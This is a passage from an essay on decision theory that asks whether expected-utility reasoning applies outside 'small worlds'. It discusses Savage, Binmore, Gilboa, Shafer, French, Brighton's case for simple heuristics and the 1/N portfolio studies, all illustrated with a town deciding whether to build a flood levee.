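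One problem is that "small world" has changed its meaning. In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) use the term for problems whose relevant features are certain and uncontroversial. A manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible to hold 12 ounces of soup faces a small world, because geometry gives the can's best dimensions. A company designing a flight control system faces a large one, because it can't foresee all the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

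For Savage, a small world is a simplified description that someone adopts, so every problem has small worlds, including planning a picnic and buying a car. By his definition, the rule "use expected utility only in small worlds" hardly restricts the town, because its table already describes a small world, though the town still has to ask whether the table is a good one. By Brighton and Gigerenzer's definition, the town couldn't use expected utility at all, because nothing about the river is as certain as the geometry of a can.

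### Binmore's extension of the theory

Binmore has also proposed a rule for what to do after a surprise. Suppose Alice has settled on her probabilities in a small world, and then something happens that she had never considered. She needs finer states, but she has only her old probabilities. Binmore uses them to bound the probability of each new event. The event's *lower probability* is the probability of the largest old event inside it, and its *upper probability* is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it.

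In one version of Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Alice's old events are "red", with probability 1/3, and "not red", with probability 2/3. The only old event inside "white" is the impossible one, and the smallest old event that contains "white" is "not red", so the probability of white lies between 0 and 2/3.

Binmore then values a bet using an average of the two bounds, which may be an arithmetic or a geometric mean. Suppose the town starts from model 1 and discovers groundwater, which can flood the streets only while the river stays within its banks. With equal weights on the two bounds, simple bets have these values:

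| The bet pays 1 unit if there is | Lower | Upper | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a groundwater flood | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0 |
| no groundwater flood | 0.02 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The arithmetic mean for a groundwater flood is close to one half. Binmore finds the geometric mean more attractive, because it builds in aversion to ambiguity and lets people keep updating the bounds by Bayes' rule. But it values the two bets at 0 and 0.14, although one of them is certain to pay 1. The values also depend on the weights. If the town puts nine tenths of the weight on the lower bound, the arithmetic mean for a groundwater flood is about 0.1.

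The bounds are so wide because the rule assumes that Alice has only her old beliefs to use. That may be true in the first minutes after a surprise. Once the town has looked at its cellars, it knows more than the rule allows for and needs another way to turn that knowledge into a number. Binmore calls for classifying large worlds so that people can fit a decision theory to each kind. Someone would then have to judge which kind of world the town is in.

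### Consistent beliefs with nothing behind them

The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reach a similar conclusion in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* without relying on the size of the world. In their example, you see a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and don't know whether these are enzymes, features of an ancient grammar or mathematical objects. You then have to say how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites.

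Under Savage's axioms, your choices must imply some probability that all cydophines are abordites. You might say 50%, since you have no reason to lean either way. But you could also divide the possibilities into four: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, nothing is both, or the two classes only partly overlap. Treating those four as equally likely gives 25%. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick a number and insist that it is the probability, even though any number would be consistent with the axioms.

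Gilboa and colleagues also describe someone who is certain that smoking is harmless. No evidence can raise this person's probability of harm above zero. The person is consistent but irrational, so rationality has to include *external* coherence, with data and scientific reasoning, as well as the internal coherence that the axioms describe. They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person could satisfy by being equally cruel to everyone.

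These demands can conflict. Suppose a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could invent a prior and maximize expected utility, but could hardly defend the result to bereaved parents. The official could instead follow the profession's usual practice, which favours the status quo for no good reason, or guard against the worst case, which can violate the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues think there may be no perfectly rational choice, and that one can only ask which choice is more rational.

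They find the axioms more persuasive when the problem itself defines the states. An urn with balls of three colours has three states, and a person can easily imagine and rank all eight win-or-lose bets on them. In Karni and Vierø's framework, however, each state specifies what every act would lead to. If a town has three acts (a levee, a warning system or nothing) and three consequences (dry streets, flooded streets or poisoned wells), it has 3³ = 27 states. Under Savage's theory, the town must then rank every function from those states to the consequences, which means ranking 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, imaginary acts. It can carry out only three of them. It will also never learn which state was true, because it will never see what the rejected acts would have led to.

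A Bayesian can reply that the town doesn't have to rank trillions of acts directly, since a few judgments of probability and utility determine the whole ranking. That is correct, but the Bayesian can then no longer use the town's preferences to justify the probabilities. The probabilities need some other justification, as Gilboa and colleagues maintain.

Shafer argues that Savage's case for the theory depends on assumptions about people's preferences that experiments have refuted. People often don't have settled probabilities and preferences to elicit, and have to construct them. He therefore regards an expected-utility analysis as an analogy with a gambler's problem, and its support might come from that analogy. On this account, saying that the flood probability is 2% means that the town is in much the same position as someone who must either pay 3 units or draw one of a hundred balls, two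 of which cost the holder 100 units.

On Shafer's view, the question of which model to use is an ordinary question about how well an analogy fits. The analogy is fairly good for a river with centuries of steady records and poor for groundwater that nobody has measured. Shafer adds that a different kind of argument is sometimes more convincing. This view abandons any sharp line between worlds where the theory applies and worlds where it doesn't, but it provides no measure of how good an analogy is.

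Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, develops a similar view and adds that what is relevant to a decision depends on the goal a person adopts for it. Groundwater is irrelevant if the town's goal is to keep the river out, but relevant if the goal is to keep the streets dry. However, a town can adopt the broader goal and still not think of groundwater.

### Several small worlds side by side

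If no single table is adequate, people can use more than one. The decision analyst Simon French has proposed analysing a problem in several small worlds in parallel, calculating expected utility in each, and letting the decision-makers weigh the results.

The levee town could draw up three tables. In the first, which covers the river and uses model 2, the levee is better by 3 units. In the second, which covers rain falling on the town itself, the levee is worse by 4 units because it traps the water. In the third, which covers the town's finances, the levee uses up the money set aside for a school. The council would then read all three tables and decide.

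Merging the tables, as an objector might suggest, would require joint probabilities and common utilities that nobody has. If the council trusted both tables equally and they used the same scale, it could add the figures for the river and the rain, which gives a net loss of 1 unit. But one table may rest on long records and the other on a hydrologist's guess, and there may be no agreed way to weigh floods against schools. Karnofsky's formula could combine the tables only if somebody could say how uncertain each one is.

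French's proposal uses expected utility where it is most useful, to work out what follows from a definite set of assumptions. It openly leaves the rest to judgment, so it does not attempt a reduction. But nobody can check that judgment the way they can check the calculations. Two councils with the same three tables could decide differently, and a council that had already made up its mind could give most weight to whichever table supported its choice.

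### Rules that ignore information

Some critics of expected utility think that outside small worlds people can do better than unaided judgment by following very simple rules. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compares two methods of guessing where a burglar lives from the places he has burgled. One takes the average position of the crimes. The other models how burglaries become less likely with distance from the burglar's home and picks the most probable location. For one offender in Baltimore County with 15 recorded burglaries, the second method found his home almost exactly, while the first missed by about 1.5 kilometres. But when Brighton repeatedly gave both methods random samples of those crimes, the average was more accurate for samples of fewer than nine.

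The explanation is a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, and *variance* is how much they vary from one sample to another. When data are scarce, a detailed model can have low bias but high variance, because it fits chance patterns in the sample.

The same thing can happen to the town. Suppose the true flood probability is 6%. If the town always assumes 4%, it is off by 2 percentage points, a squared error of 4. If it uses the frequency of floods in its records, it is right on average, but its average squared error is 564 divided by the number of years. With 50 years of records this is about 11, so the town does better by ignoring them. It would need more than about 141 years of records to do better by using them. If the true probability were 15%, though, the fixed guess would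 have a squared error of 121, and using 50 years of records would be far better.

Brighton gives examples from business and finance too. One study compared ways of predicting which customers would buy again. A detailed probability model was right for 75% of clothing customers, 74% of airline customers and 77% of music customers. Managers' rules of thumb, that customers who hadn't bought anything for a certain time wouldn't buy again, were right for 83%, 77% and 77% respectively. In another study, of 8,500 American banks, when the samples were small, a single measure of liquidity predicted failures better than a model with all five standard indicators.

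Brighton chose these cases to show what simple models can do, and he denies that they always perform better. He thinks theorists of rationality neglect variance because they assume an accurate model of the environment and then ask what would be optimal in it. In his view, many problems have no known optimum, and it is enough to show that one rule predicts better than another.

This evidence is good, but it doesn't show that small and large worlds need different theories. The world in the flood example is very simple, since the years are independent and the probability never changes. The fixed guess does better there because the data are scarce. The example shows that people shouldn't treat an estimate as exact, and a Bayesian who gives weight to earlier knowledge doesn't do that.

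### Equal shares against optimal portfolios

The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from finance. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets if you care only about the average and variance of the return. To use his formula, investors estimate the assets' expected returns, variances and correlations from past data. The simple alternative, known as the 1/N rule, is to put the same amount into each of the N assets.

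DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of data, always judging a portfolio by returns that had played no part in choosing it. They used three measures:

- the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation
- the *certainty-equivalent return*, the safe return that an investor who cares about mean and variance would accept in exchange for the portfolio
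- turnover, or how much trading the strategy requires.

None of the 14 other strategies was consistently better than 1/N. According to Brighton, 1/N ranked first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

An example in an earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, shows how optimizing can go wrong. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best division is half and half. Now suppose an investor overestimates the first asset's return at 9%. Because the standard deviations are equal, the optimal holdings are in proportion to

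9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

These add up to 0.17. An error of one percentage point has produced an absurd portfolio, with 1.08 / 0.17, or 635%, of the investor's money in the first asset, paid for by selling borrowed shares of the second worth 535%.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the basic optimizing strategy would need to beat 1/N. With figures typical of the American stock market, it needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

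DeMiguel and colleagues stated that they were using 1/N as a benchmark, not recommending it. They expected optimizing to do better when there are few assets, the record is long, and choosing well offers a large true advantage. Popular accounts often treat their study as evidence that simple rules are better, but the blogger Collins found that "the story gets messier" after following Gigerenzer's references back to the study in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*.

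Later researchers have disputed how general the result is. Some have proposed strategies that they say beat equal shares, for example by using better models of how volatility changes. Li objects that tests on a small number of datasets can suffer from selection bias, and compares equal shares with 13 such strategies across many datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and concluded that equal shares are still hard to beat.

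The study gives strong reason not to put rough estimates into a sensitive formula. Several of the 14 models were Bayesian attempts to allow for errors in the estimates, and they didn't reliably beat 1/N either, so ignoring uncertainty isn't the only problem. But those models used particular priors. If an investor dislikes risk and has beliefs that treat all the assets alike, equal shares maximize expected utility. The study therefore shows that several sophisticated ways of maximizing expected utility were no better than starting from the belief that no asset stands out, but it can't show that maximizing expected utility is a mistake.

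### Is a simple rule chosen for its expected results?

A defender of expected utility can further argue that people use 1/N, or guess a burglar's home from the average position of his crimes, presumably because they expect to do better that way. If so, they are comparing acts by their expected results, and the theory applies outside small worlds.

One form of this reply makes the reduction empty. Brighton discusses critics who point out that any rule with consistent preferences maximizes something, and that every method of prediction contains an implicit prior. An observer can therefore always find beliefs that make an investor's rule the best one, including for an investor who chose the Markowitz formula. Because the observer can do this for either rule, it gives an investor no reason to choose one over the other.

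Brighton's own answer is that a rule can do well even when its implicit assumptions are false. The naive Bayes classifier, a common method for sorting items into classes, assumes that an item's features are independent within each class. This is hardly ever true, but the method often works well with little data. So the beliefs that would make it optimal don't explain its success.

The reply has more content if the investor makes an actual forecast. Suppose she thinks 1/N has an 80% chance of beating the optimizing strategy by 1 unit and a 20% chance of doing worse by 3. Its expected advantage is 0.2 units, so she should use it. If she thought the chances were 70% and 30%, its expected advantage would be −0.2 units and she should not. This is a real application of expected utility, and it could have favored the optimizing strategy.

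The investor's choice of model is also a decision in another small world, with two states and a probability of 80%. If she got that figure from the seven datasets, she is assuming that they resemble the market she will invest in. Li questions this assumption when he complains about selection bias, and he addresses the problem by collecting more datasets. The calculation replaces a question about expected returns with one about how representative the tests are. The new question may well be easier to answer, which would help the investor, but she still relies on a model.

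The reply weakens the claim that expected results have no place outside small worlds. Brighton ranks methods by their average error, and DeMiguel and colleagues judge portfolios partly by certainty-equivalent return, a measure of an investor's expected utility. Brighton insists that such comparisons are only relative and involve no claim to have found the best possible rule. But maximizing expected utility is also relative, because it picks out the best act on a list and doesn't guarantee that the list contains a good one. The two sides differ mainly over whether the numbers should come from a tested record of how rules have performed or from a model of the process that the rules are meant to predict.

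Such records exist for burglars, banks, customers and shares because there are many cases of each. The town has no record of how levees perform above groundwater like its own. It could still adopt a simple rule, such as copying the nearest town downstream, but the success of 1/N is no reason to expect that rule to prevent flooding.
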